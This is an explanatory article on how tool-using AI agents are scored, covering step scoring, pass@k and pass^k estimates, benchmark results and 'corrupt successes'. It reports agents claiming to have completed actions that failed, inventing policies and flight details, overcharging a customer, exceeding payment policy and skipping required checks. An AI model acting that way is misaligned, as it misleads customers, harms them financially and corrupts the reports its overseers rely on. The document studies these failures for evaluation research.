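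The measure also counts an invalid call as a fault, although Lu and colleagues expect agents to discover ToolSandbox's dependencies by trial and error. An agent that tries to send a message, reads the error and then turns on cellular service behaves as they expect, but it loses most of its prefix score. It could often have checked the setting first, and it should where failed calls cost money or lock an account, but on a phone the failed attempt does no harm. The forbidden edit in Dana's task, however, counts as valid because the contacts tool accepts it. Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge that an executable run can still be unsafe or wrong.

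### Efficiency and the use of evidence

The simplest measure of efficiency is the number of turns. Lu and colleagues reported it separately from the milestone score and found that Claude 3 Opus used fewer turns than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o scored higher. But turn counts don't show whether a lookup was necessary.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, developed a method called TRACE that tries to make this distinction. It stores every call and its result in an "evidence bank". Once the agent has answered correctly, an LLM judge picks out the smallest part of that evidence that supports the answer:

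efficiency = necessary pieces of evidence / all pieces of evidence

If the judge decided that only the lookup, the change to cellular service and the final message were necessary in Dana's task, the run would score 3/7, or 0.43. The score doesn't account for shorter routes through tools the agent never used, so an agent can score 1 on a roundabout route if every step contributed something.

TRACE also scores hallucination and adaptivity. It counts a step as a hallucination if the evidence collected so far doesn't support the step's written reasoning, even if the agent already knew the fact and is right. Adaptivity is the share of tool failures after which the agent acknowledges the problem and tries a sensible alternative.

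Kim and colleagues tested the judge by inserting flaws, such as an unnecessary call or an invented fact, into correct solutions to questions about images. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, TRACE labeled steps as efficient or wasteful with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 86.1% when the same model read the whole run without an evidence bank. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE raised accuracy from 55.7% to 70.5%. The flaws were artificial, so the judge may do worse on mistakes that agents make themselves.

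Kim and colleagues then used TRACE to compare agents that gave a similar share of correct answers. These models are now old, but the results show what the extra scores can add:

| Model | Correct answers | Efficiency | Steps without hallucination | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.8% | 93.3% | 97.8% | 80.6% |
| o3-mini | 52.6% | 93.8% | 99.4% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.0% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 79.7% |

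The main difference is that o3-mini coped worse when a tool was unavailable, which matters to a developer whose tools often fail. The small differences in efficiency matter less, and a lower efficiency score isn't always worse. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, GPT-4.1 had already found the name of a café but made another call as a precaution, which TRACE counts as waste. The same habit could be valuable before a large refund, but the questions in this test don't involve records that can be changed, so an agent had little to gain from being careful.

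### Whether step scoring punishes valid routes

People can complete most tasks in several ways, and a scorer that knows only one of them will mark the others as mistakes. An agent could turn on cellular service before it looks up Dana, for example, and a strict comparison with the reference order would fail it. This is the main objection to step scoring, and a reason to prefer end-state scoring for tasks where the route doesn't matter. (Lu and colleagues make the same complaint about τ-bench, but mistakenly, since τ-bench scores the end state.)

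Kim and colleagues collected runs that were all correct and efficient and differed only in the order of their calls, so a fair scorer should have given every run about 100. They used these runs to compare TRACE with PIPA, an earlier method that uses a language model to judge whether each step is consistent with the ones before it.

| Judge | TRACE, mean ± standard deviation | PIPA, mean ± standard deviation |
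|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.7 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.9 ± 2.3 | 84.0 ± 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.1 ± 8.7 | 24.9 ± 12.9 |

PIPA lowered the scores of valid runs and scored them differently depending on the order of their steps, especially when the agent had several images to process in parallel. The comparison somewhat favors TRACE, because PIPA wasn't designed to measure efficiency. Still, the result shows that a step scorer can penalize valid runs even when it doesn't compare them with a reference sequence.

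A partial order, as in ToolSandbox, avoids penalizing harmless reordering, but it doesn't help when an agent replaces one step with another. If the agent found Dana's number in an old text message instead of the contacts, it would miss milestone B and score 2/3, even though it sent the right message to the right person. Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by giving each domain one main search tool, which limits the number of routes. That works in a simulated phone but not in a company whose systems overlap. Milestones also take a lot of work. One expert wrote each scenario, another tried to complete it, and several agents then ran it at least four times to expose errors in the milestones.

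Testers can instead list several accepted paths. To build their test set, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o for every order of the original calls that respected their dependencies, then kept only the runs that three language models, including GPT-4o, all accepted as valid. Such a list can grow quickly, since five independent lookups have 120 possible orders, and it still leaves out routes that use different tools. Kim and colleagues consider it impractical to write down every valid path, so they designed TRACE to work without such a list.

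The most flexible approach replaces the script with constraints, which rule out certain steps and allow everything else. Prefix executability works this way, since any sequence of valid calls gets full marks. *GroundEval* (2026) applies constraints to the evidence behind an answer. Even a true answer is invalid if the agent couldn't have reached it from the information it was allowed to see at the time. For example, an agent that correctly guesses a customer's balance without opening the account would fail.

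Noorain and colleagues' rescoring, which gives credit for correct continuations after a mistake, follows a similar principle. They acknowledge that a call then no longer has one right answer, that scores from different systems become harder to compare, and that an agent can get most calls right without completing the task. Constraint-based scoring in general has this last weakness, because it allows unanticipated routes, including pointless and harmful ones that break no stated constraint.

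It is unclear how often step scoring marks good runs as failures. Kim and colleagues' test used reordered solutions, not routes that agents had found themselves. Winata and colleagues don't report how many of their failed conversations reached the user's goal in another way. Their LLM judge rated Claude Opus 4.6's conversations 4.98 out of 5 for helpfulness, although the model failed all three runs on about half of the tasks. The reference calls may be too strict, or the judge may be too lenient, and its ratings agreed only moderately with people's. Testers could check by collecting runs with correct final records but low step scores and having people who know the domain decide whether each route was acceptable.

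## Scoring repeated runs of the same task

Testers can't tell from a single run whether an agent would succeed again, so they run the same task several times, each time from a fresh copy of the records, and count the successes. They usually summarize the counts with pass@k and pass^k.

### What pass@k and pass^k mean

pass@k ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k independent runs of a task succeeds. pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k of them succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, then:

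pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. When k is 1, both equal the average success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless the agent always or never succeeds.

pass@k comes from research on code generation, where a programmer can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench, because a customer-service agent has to get the same kind of request right every time and can't offer the customer the best of several attempts.

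### Estimating them from a limited number of runs

Testers don't know p, so they run the task n times and count c successes. Estimating pass^k as (c/n)^k gives a result that is too high on average. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and testers run it twice to estimate pass^2, whose true value is 0.25. A quarter of the time they see two successes and estimate 1, half the time they see one success and estimate 0.25, and a quarter of the time they see none and estimate 0. The average estimate is 0.375. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this "plug-in" formula amounts to drawing k runs with replacement, so it can count the same successful run more than once.

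Drawing without replacement fixes this. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Of these groups, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures, which gives the estimates:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Each group has k different runs, so the chance that all of them succeed is p^k. The pass^k estimate is the share of groups in which every run succeeds, so its expected value is also p^k. The groups overlap, which affects how much the estimate varies but not its average. The same reasoning works for pass@k, with failures in place of successes.

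For example, suppose an agent handles the kettle refund correctly in 6 of 8 runs. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them include only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The plug-in formula would give 0.32. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because with only two failures, every group of four includes a success. Four new runs could still all fail, and if p is 0.75, that would happen in about one of every 256 sets of four.

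Estimates of pass^k are coarse when k is close to n, the number of runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and therefore has an estimated pass^8 of 2.2%. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^8 is about 17%. Only nine successes would give an estimate close to that, 20%. Ten would give 100%, and fewer than eight would give zero. The estimates are right on average, but any one of them can be far off, so testers should average over many tasks or use many more runs than k.

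Both formulas also assume that the runs are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this requires earlier attempts to leave nothing behind that affects later ones. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that even after a proper reset, runs can share hidden conditions such as the state of a cache. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on days when its servers work well and 30% of the time on bad days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Its average is 60%, so pass^2 would be 36% if runs were independent. But two runs on the same day both succeed 45% of the time, so testing on a single day would make the agent look more consistent than it is.

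### Why the average isn't enough

Like the two agents that both averaged 60% in the earlier example, agents with the same average can differ greatly in consistency. pass^k puts a number on the difference:

| | Always solves half the tasks | Solves every task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@8 | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| pass^8 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

A company could use the more consistent agent by learning which requests it handles and sending the others to people. It couldn't do that with the other agent, because any request might go wrong.

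The pass^8 score is the chance that an agent will correctly serve eight customers with the same problem, not its next eight customers. If each customer brings a randomly chosen task, either agent has a 50% chance of serving each one correctly, and so only a 0.4% chance of serving all eight correctly. Pass^k is useful because it shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks or spread across all of them.

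In the original τ-bench tests of 2024, Yao and colleagues found that the best agent, GPT-4o, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of the same task, was below 25%. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, though agents' results still vary between runs.

In the more recent *T1-BENCH* results, which of two models looks better depends on whether the user can try again. Winata and colleagues ran each model three times on each task. The small model Gemma 4 E2B solved 56.0% of tasks at least once, compared with 50.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus solved 34.5% in all three runs, compared with only 28.4% for Gemma.

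### How Thinkingbox-Bench works

Thinkingbox-Bench, which Li and colleagues at Microsoft released in August 2026, is the largest test of this kind with a simulated user and changeable records. It has 507 tasks, and each model attempts every task 20 times, for 10,140 runs per model.

The tasks are set in five invented organizations: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consultancy. Li and colleagues based the workflows on confidential support cases from real companies but invented all the people and records. The databases are small, with 72 to 231 rows, but the agent has to coordinate several systems. The consultancy has 18, including systems for approvals, staff records and equipment. Policies run from 945 words for the shop to 3,684 for the hotel chain, and a typical task needs four to nine actions.

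Each run starts with fresh records and the same opening message. A simulated user, played by GPT-5.4-mini, can then send up to ten follow-up messages. It is instructed to stay cooperative and keep the same goal.

Afterwards, a program checks the final records for missing, wrong or unrequested changes. Technical failures, such as a model's server not responding, also count against the agent.

Li and colleagues tested how much these checks add by applying looser criteria to 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had finished cleanly and made at least one write call, so a tester who looked only for those signs would have accepted the run. In 43%, the final records contained something the task didn't call for.

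### Results over 20 runs

The table shows six of the 18 models. "Mixed" tasks are those that the model solved in some runs but not others.

| Model | Average success rate | pass@20 | Reported pass^20 | Always solved | Never solved | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 | 67 | 358 |
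| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 54 | 415 |

With exactly 20 runs per task, pass@20 is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once, and the share it solved every time is an unbiased estimate of pass^20. The difference is the share of mixed tasks, which the model solved in some runs but not others. That share is 32% for Claude Opus 5 (160 of 507 tasks) and 82% for Qwen3.8-27B (415 tasks), a much smaller model with public weights.

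The reported pass^20 figures don't quite support this subtraction, because they seem to mix two methods. Li and colleagues chose the plug-in formula, which is biased upward, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with even one failure in 20 runs and so can't distinguish between weak models. The plug-in formula gives Qwen 10.93%, although Qwen solved only 7.5% of tasks in every run. Claude's 47.53% is exactly the share of tasks it solved in every run. The plug-in formula would have given Claude a higher figure unless none of its mixed tasks had 16 or more successes, which is unlikely because those tasks averaged 12. The task counts are therefore a better basis for comparison.

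Mixed tasks are a sign of brittleness, unless something other than the agent caused the results to differ. GPT-6 Astra has the fewest mixed tasks of the six, partly because it failed 147 tasks every time. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so most of those 147 were solvable.

The number of mixed tasks also depends on how many runs the testers make. An agent that succeeds at a task 99% of the time has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs and an 87% chance in 200. A task counts as mixed whether the agent fails one run of 20 or 19 of them, so the count measures how widespread inconsistency is but not how severe. Qwen's inconsistency was both widespread and severe, with the model failing its mixed tasks in about nine of 20 runs on average.

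### Whether the drop is only arithmetic

Pass^20 adds information to an agent's average success rate because tasks differ in difficulty. If every task were equally hard, pass^20 would just be the average raised to the 20th power, which is lower than the average for any agent that succeeds only some of the time. Claude Opus 5's average of 66.5% would then give a pass^20 of 0.03%, but it solved 47.5% of tasks 20 times in a row. Qwen's average would give 0.0002%, but its actual pass^20 was 7.5%. GPT-4o's pass^8 on τ-bench in 2024 was nearly 25%, compared with the 2% that equally hard tasks would give.

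The agents did better than this calculation predicts because their successes were concentrated in certain tasks. At the other extreme, if an agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its pass^20 would equal its average success rate. The average sets only these two limits, and where an agent's pass^20 falls between them depends on how consistent the agent is.

The case of k = 2 shows this most clearly. Let μ be the average success rate over tasks and τ² the variance of the success rates between tasks. Since pass^2 is the average of p²:

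pass^2 = μ² + τ²

μ − pass^2 = average of p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single run's result. It is greatest when an agent succeeds half the time and zero when the result is always the same. The drop from the average to pass^2 therefore measures run-to-run variation, and the amount by which pass^2 exceeds μ² measures differences in difficulty between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu use the same separation to calculate the uncertainty in benchmark scores.

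A model's average score does not determine its pass^20. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have averages within a percentage point of each other, but GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks in every run and Kimi-K3 solved only 68.

A pass^20 score can mislead when read alone. An agent that succeeds in 97% of its runs on every task would have a pass^20 of only 54%. Whether that is alarming depends on what happens in the other 3% of runs, so pass^20 is most informative alongside the average success rate and the number of tasks that the agent passes in some runs and fails in others.

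### How the runs failed

Li and colleagues used a program to sort the failed runs into four classes based on signs in the messages, tool calls and results. The percentages below are shares of each model's failures, and the average covers 14 models.

| Class | What happened | Average | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3.8-27B | o3-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | The agent didn't recover from an error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup | 79.9% | 96.4% | 78.6% | 67.4% |
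| No state-changing action | The agent found the information but never made a required change | 2.9% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Incomplete user resolution | The agent stopped too early or left the user with an incomplete answer | 7.0% | 0.8% | 16.1% | 0.9% |
| Wrong state update | The agent made a change, but the wrong one | 10.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 27.8% |

In one run, a bank employee named Daniel Wright asked for write access to an internal application. He had just been promoted, and the policy allowed it. The agent tried to grant the access, but the tool returned an error because Daniel already had an account with read-only access. The agent should have removed the old access first. Instead, it told him it had updated his access.

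In one example of the wrong update, Maria Rodriguez asked her car insurer for more time to pay $210. The agent looked up her history and found two earlier payment arrangements, the maximum for her type of customer, but granted a third. All the tools worked normally, so neither the agent nor a tester looking only for errors would have seen a warning in the results.

The agent can also fail to make a required change that the customer didn't ask for. Sarah Martinez asked about the status of her support ticket for a missing package. The agent found the ticket, told her it was open, and ended the conversation after she thanked it. But the policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated.

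The share of tool errors probably overstates how often they cause failures. The program checks for the classes in a fixed order, starting with tool usage, and assigns each run to the first one that fits. If an agent fails to find one record and later changes the wrong one, the run counts as a tool error, even if the wrong change mattered more. Li and colleagues describe the classes as observable signs, not unique causes. The differences between domains are still useful. For example, wrong updates made up 30% of failures at the car insurer but 4% at the hotel chain.

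### Where the variation comes from

Part of the variation between runs comes from sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. At temperature 0, it should always choose the most likely token. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for most agents and 0.3 for the simulated user, so both could behave differently on each run. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues had used 0 for the agent and 1.0 for the simulated user, so much of the variation there presumably began with the simulated user's wording.

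Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make runs identical. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 attempts by three models at software-repair tasks, which involve no simulated user. Whole-benchmark scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at higher settings. Servers process many requests together, and small rounding differences can change which token has the highest probability.

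Small differences then grow as the run continues. In two runs of one task at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning before continuing with "Let me search for" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first phrase led the model to search a single file and make a repair in the wrong place, while the second led it to search the whole directory and make a correct repair.

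A lower temperature can also make an agent worse. With the same software, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. A larger model, Devstral-2, did equally well at both settings.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, went further and also kept each model's output from depending on which other requests the server was processing. They tested three small models that operate a simulated desktop computer. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two models and fell for the other, but for each model it remained well below the average success rate. Since the models' own randomness had been removed, the remaining differences between runs presumably began in the simulated computer.

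Unclear instructions also contributed to the inconsistency between runs. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. An agent that has to guess what the user meant may guess differently each time. In those tasks it couldn't ask for clarification, as it could with a simulated user.

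The simulated user may add variation, but Li and colleagues didn't measure its effect on success directly. They did check whether its messages were consistent with its instructions and the conversation. In a sample of 15,000 conversations, the user wrote nothing after its fixed opening message in 39%, so it couldn't have caused variation in those. In the rest, two language models judged that 6.3% of its messages contained an unsupported or contradictory claim that mattered to the task. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of these judgments, so the true rate may be lower.

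These errors can't explain most of Qwen's inconsistency, since the judges flagged only 2% of the simulated user's messages in its conversations and Qwen failed its mixed tasks nearly half the time. They may matter more for GPT-5.4, where the judges flagged 10%. To separate the agent's inconsistency from the simulated user's, testers could save a conversation partway through and then resample only the agent's next steps, or only the user's.

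### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on how small an improvement testers want to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same 500 coding tasks ten times and found that the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With typical variation, testers would need about nine runs per agent to reliably detect a real improvement of two points, and about 36 to detect one point. An improvement of ten points would usually show up in a single run.

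Those numbers apply to comparisons on a fixed set of tasks. To estimate how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, testers also need enough tasks. For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average score as:

variance = τ² / M + q / (N × M)

τ² is again the variance in success rates between tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p). More runs per task reduce only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, which is far too small.

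In Thinkingbox-Bench, random variation between runs of the same task would contribute a standard error of only 0.5 points across the 10,140 runs, even if an agent solved every task half the time. Claude Opus 5's standard error is 1.9 points, so nearly all of it comes from the choice of tasks, and running each task 40 times instead of 20 would hardly reduce it.

More runs give a better estimate of how reliable an agent is on a particular task, but even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Twenty runs are therefore too few to show whether an agent will send a refund to the wrong card once in a thousand times.

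### When pass@k is the right measure

pass@k is appropriate when someone can recognize a successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm. In software repair, an agent can try five times in separate copies of the code, and a programmer can keep a version that passes the tests. With one set-up, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. A refund agent can't normally work this way. Its failed attempts may already have moved money, and the company has no list of correct final records to compare them with.

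pass@k is also useful to people who develop agents, because it shows which tasks an agent can do at all. But a high k also rewards luck. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 runs.

Milletarì and Kundu, who also worked on Thinkingbox-Bench, used both measures to examine how further training had changed Qwen3.8-27B. Li and colleagues had trained the model by rewarding successful runs on a separate set of tasks, which raised its average success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%. Its pass^5 and pass^20 rose while its pass@5 and pass@20 hardly changed, so the training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. Its observed success rate rose on 291 tasks but fell on 126, though some of those changes were small enough to be due to chance.

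## Successful runs that break rules or do damage

τ-bench can count a run as a success even if the agent broke the shop's rules or told the customer something false. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls such runs corrupt successes and estimates that they make up 27% to 78% of τ-bench successes, depending on the model and domain.

### Corrupt successes and other outcomes

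A request to refund the leaking kettle could end in any of these ways:

| Outcome | Final records | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | £30 refunded | Checked the order, waited for the customer's yes and reported the refund accurately |
| Inefficient success | £30 refunded | Did the same, but looked up the order four times |
| Corrupt success | £30 refunded | Issued the refund before she agreed, or told her that £40 was coming |
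| Honest failure | No refund | Got an error from the refund tool and told her so |
| False success | No refund | Got an error from the refund tool and told her the money was on its way |

An inefficient success wastes time and computing power, but it doesn't mislead anyone or break any rules. Cao and colleagues score efficiency separately, so extra lookups don't make a success corrupt. After an honest failure, the customer at least knows she still needs help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls a run a "false success" when the agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't. End-state scoring already counts those runs as failures.

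### How Procedure-Aware Evaluation works

Cao and colleagues developed Procedure-Aware Evaluation to find corrupt successes. It sorts everything the agent does into reads, writes and messages. Because messages count as actions, testers can check them as strictly as write calls. It also keeps the policy, the tool results and the whole conversation, so testers can compare what the agent had seen with what it said and did.

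Four consistency checks make these comparisons. Two further conditions concern how the agent treated the customer.

| Condition | What testers compare | How an agent could fail it with the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The rules and the agent's actions | It issues the refund without waiting for a yes |
| Policy faithfulness | The rules and what the agent says about them | It invents a 90-day refund period |
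| Data faithfulness | Tool results and what the agent says about them | It says the kettle cost £40 |
| Execution consistency | The agent's claims about its actions and its actual calls | It says it has issued the refund but never called the tool |
| Intent adherence | The customer's wishes and the agent's conduct | It transfers her to a colleague after she has refused a transfer |
| Question fulfillment | The customer's questions and the agent's answers | It ignores her question about when the money will arrive |

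Each condition equals 1 if it holds throughout the run and 0 otherwise. The method then multiplies them with U, the benchmark's own score of 1 or 0:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_df × I_ec × I_intent × I_qf

The six terms after U are the conditions, in the order of the table. Their product works as a gate because a single zero makes the whole score zero, so one false sentence in a 24-turn conversation is enough to do so. Cao and colleagues also checked the agents' tone, their handling of personal data, and whether they referred to the right account, but left these checks out of the gate because every model scored perfectly on them.

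An LLM judge, GPT-5, checked for violations. It received the policy, the task's correct outcome and the full transcript, and had to identify the turn in which each violation occurred.

### Results for three models

Cao and colleagues tested three models from 2025 as agents, with four runs per task and GPT-4.1 as the simulated user. The table compares τ-bench's own scores with the scores after the gate.

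| Domain | Agent | Success rate | After the gate | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | pass^4 after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
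| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on τ-bench's own metric but lower once the gate excluded corrupt successes. A company choosing between the two would therefore pick a different model depending on whether it counted those runs as successes.

The gate lowered GPT-5's retail success rate by about a quarter but its pass^4 by more than half, because the violations were spread over many tasks. GPT-5 completed 92% of retail tasks at least once in four runs, and 87% at least once without a violation. It could do nearly all of these tasks properly but often broke a rule on one of the four attempts, a kind of brittleness that τ-bench's own score doesn't show.

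Some of the violations would have cost customers money. In one airline task, Omar Rossi asked to upgrade his ticket from basic economy to economy. Mistral's agent told him the upgrade would cost $69, and he agreed to pay that from his gift card. The agent then upgraded the ticket and charged the card $209. The final records matched the required ones because the agent had made the right upgrade and used the right payment method.

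In another task, Aarav Garcia wanted a cheaper flight, with the refund going to a travel certificate. The tool rejected the certificate, so Kimi's agent switched to his gift card without asking him. It also told him that his second flight left at 5 p.m., although the tool result gave 11 p.m. The reference solution used the same flights and gift card, so this run also got full marks.

### How the models' violations differed

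Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and sorted the violations by type. A run could have several violations.

| Violation | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 35.1% | 30.4% | 24.2% |
| Policy faithfulness | 29.7% | 47.8% | 26.3% |
| Data faithfulness | 5.4% | 17.4% | 28.4% |
| Execution consistency | 18.9% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
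| Intent or unanswered question | 10.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% |

GPT-5 most often took actions that the policy didn't allow, such as offering unauthorized compensation or transferring customers unnecessarily. Kimi mostly misstated the rules. For example, it told one customer about a 48-hour free cancellation period that didn't exist. Mistral misstated and broke rules, and it also miscalculated refunds and invented flight details.

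Kimi's profile is the clearest of the three. GPT-5's most common type of violation appeared in 13 runs and the next in 11, and Mistral's top three appeared in 27, 25 and 23, so another set of runs could easily change either order. Some of the execution errors occurred because the simulated user said yes and ended the conversation in the same message, which left the agent no turn to act.

### How well the estimate holds up

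The manual review confirmed 124 of the 131 flagged runs, giving the judge a precision of about 95%. A large overcount in the airline domain is therefore unlikely. Judge errors can have an outsized effect on pass^4, since one false flag in four runs is enough to fail a task. But the judge wrongly flagged only two of GPT-5's roughly 90 clean airline successes, so these errors can explain little of the drop in its pass^4.

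Cao and colleagues didn't review the roughly 165 airline successes that the judge had cleared. Their review therefore doesn't measure recall, the share of real violations that the judge found, and the true rate of corrupt success could be higher than reported.

The missing recall figure matters most for GPT-5, which was both the judge and one of the models judged. If it judged its own conversations leniently, it would have missed violations in them, and nobody checked for missed violations. GPT-5's lead over Mistral is probably too large for this to explain, but its lead over Kimi in the airline domain is less certain. The change of order between Kimi and Mistral doesn't depend on how GPT-5 judged itself.

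The reviewers also started from the violations the judge reported instead of labeling the runs independently, so they may have accepted some of its mistakes. In Omar Rossi's case, Cao and colleagues say that the agent invented an original price of $131, because he had paid $161. But the $209 charge equals the new fare of $340 minus $131. The original fare was therefore probably $131, with the other $30 paying for something else, and the agent instead invented a new fare of $200. The run is corrupt either way, since Omar had agreed to pay $69.

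The gate also treats all violations alike. One of Kimi's runs failed because the agent said that basic economy tickets can't be modified and left out an exception for cabin upgrades. That counts as much as taking an extra $140 from a customer. *Willful Disobedience* uses graded scores instead. In one example, an agent cancelled two duplicate bookings at a customer's request, but lost points for remarking that her itinerary "now makes more sense", writing to her while calling tools, and not looking up the bookings again. The run scored 85 out of 100, while an all-or-nothing gate could have failed it. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. For now, the 27% to 78% range includes violations of any severity, and the share of successes that would have harmed a customer is presumably smaller.

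### Required checks that agents skip

Two other groups used code instead of an LLM judge to search runs for a narrower kind of corrupt success. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that changed a record without first looking up the facts that determine whether the policy allows the change. For example, a customer says she booked her flight this morning, and the agent cancels it under the 24-hour rule without checking the booking date. If she is telling the truth, the final records are correct, but the same behavior would produce a forbidden cancellation if she were lying.

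To find these cases, Rabinovich and colleagues had a language model turn the airline's policy into small programs that check whether each write call is allowed. They then replayed the relevant program for every write call in a run. Whenever the program looked something up, they searched the agent's earlier calls for the same or an equivalent lookup, and counted a near miss if there was none. They ran six models on a corrected version of τ²-bench's airline tasks and found near misses in 8% to 17% of runs with write calls, even though the final records were right.

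These rates are lower than Cao and colleagues' estimates, as expected, because the method ignores everything the agent says. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applied a similar check to individual write calls instead of whole runs. In a standard agent's successful runs, 25.4% of airline writes and 47.6% of retail writes lacked at least one required lookup. The figures vary with the definition and the unit of counting, but all three studies found that agents often reach the correct records by improper means.

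### How reliable LLM judges are on whole runs

Coded checks can't cover every rule, and conversations with real customers have no correct final record to compare against, so many testers rely on an LLM judge. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this practice on 2,160 τ²-bench runs, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as the agents.

The first judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the messages and tool calls but didn't receive the policy or the correct outcome. When it judged the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98% of the time. But such consistency is poor evidence of accuracy, because the judge agreed with end-state scoring on only 56% of runs and passed 92% of the runs that end-state scoring failed.

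To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the runs without seeing the automatic scores. In 11 of these runs, the agent changed records when it should have left them alone. In 55, it did everything correctly. The table shows how judges that read the full transcripts handled both groups.

| Scoring method | Received the policy | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
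|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0 | 40 |
| Rule without a language model | No | 0 | 2 |
| End-state scoring | No | 0 | 9 |

The older models passed almost everything. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, caught every forbidden change once it had the policy, but it also marked most of the correct runs as failures. Eleven forbidden changes are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the difference between 0 and 40 correct runs marked as failures is hard to attribute to chance.

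The rule in the table checks only whether the task called for any write and whether the agent made one. It did as well as end-state scoring on forbidden changes, but it can't distinguish a correct refund from an incorrect one. It missed 29 of the 53 runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing records. Someone also has to specify in advance whether each request should lead to a change.

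*PROBE* (2026) reports a judge that was too strict in the same way as GPT-5.6 Sol. Across 207 checks of four policies, the judge flagged violations in 77%, while human annotators found them in 20%. It caught 90% of the real violations, but only 24% of the violations it flagged were real.

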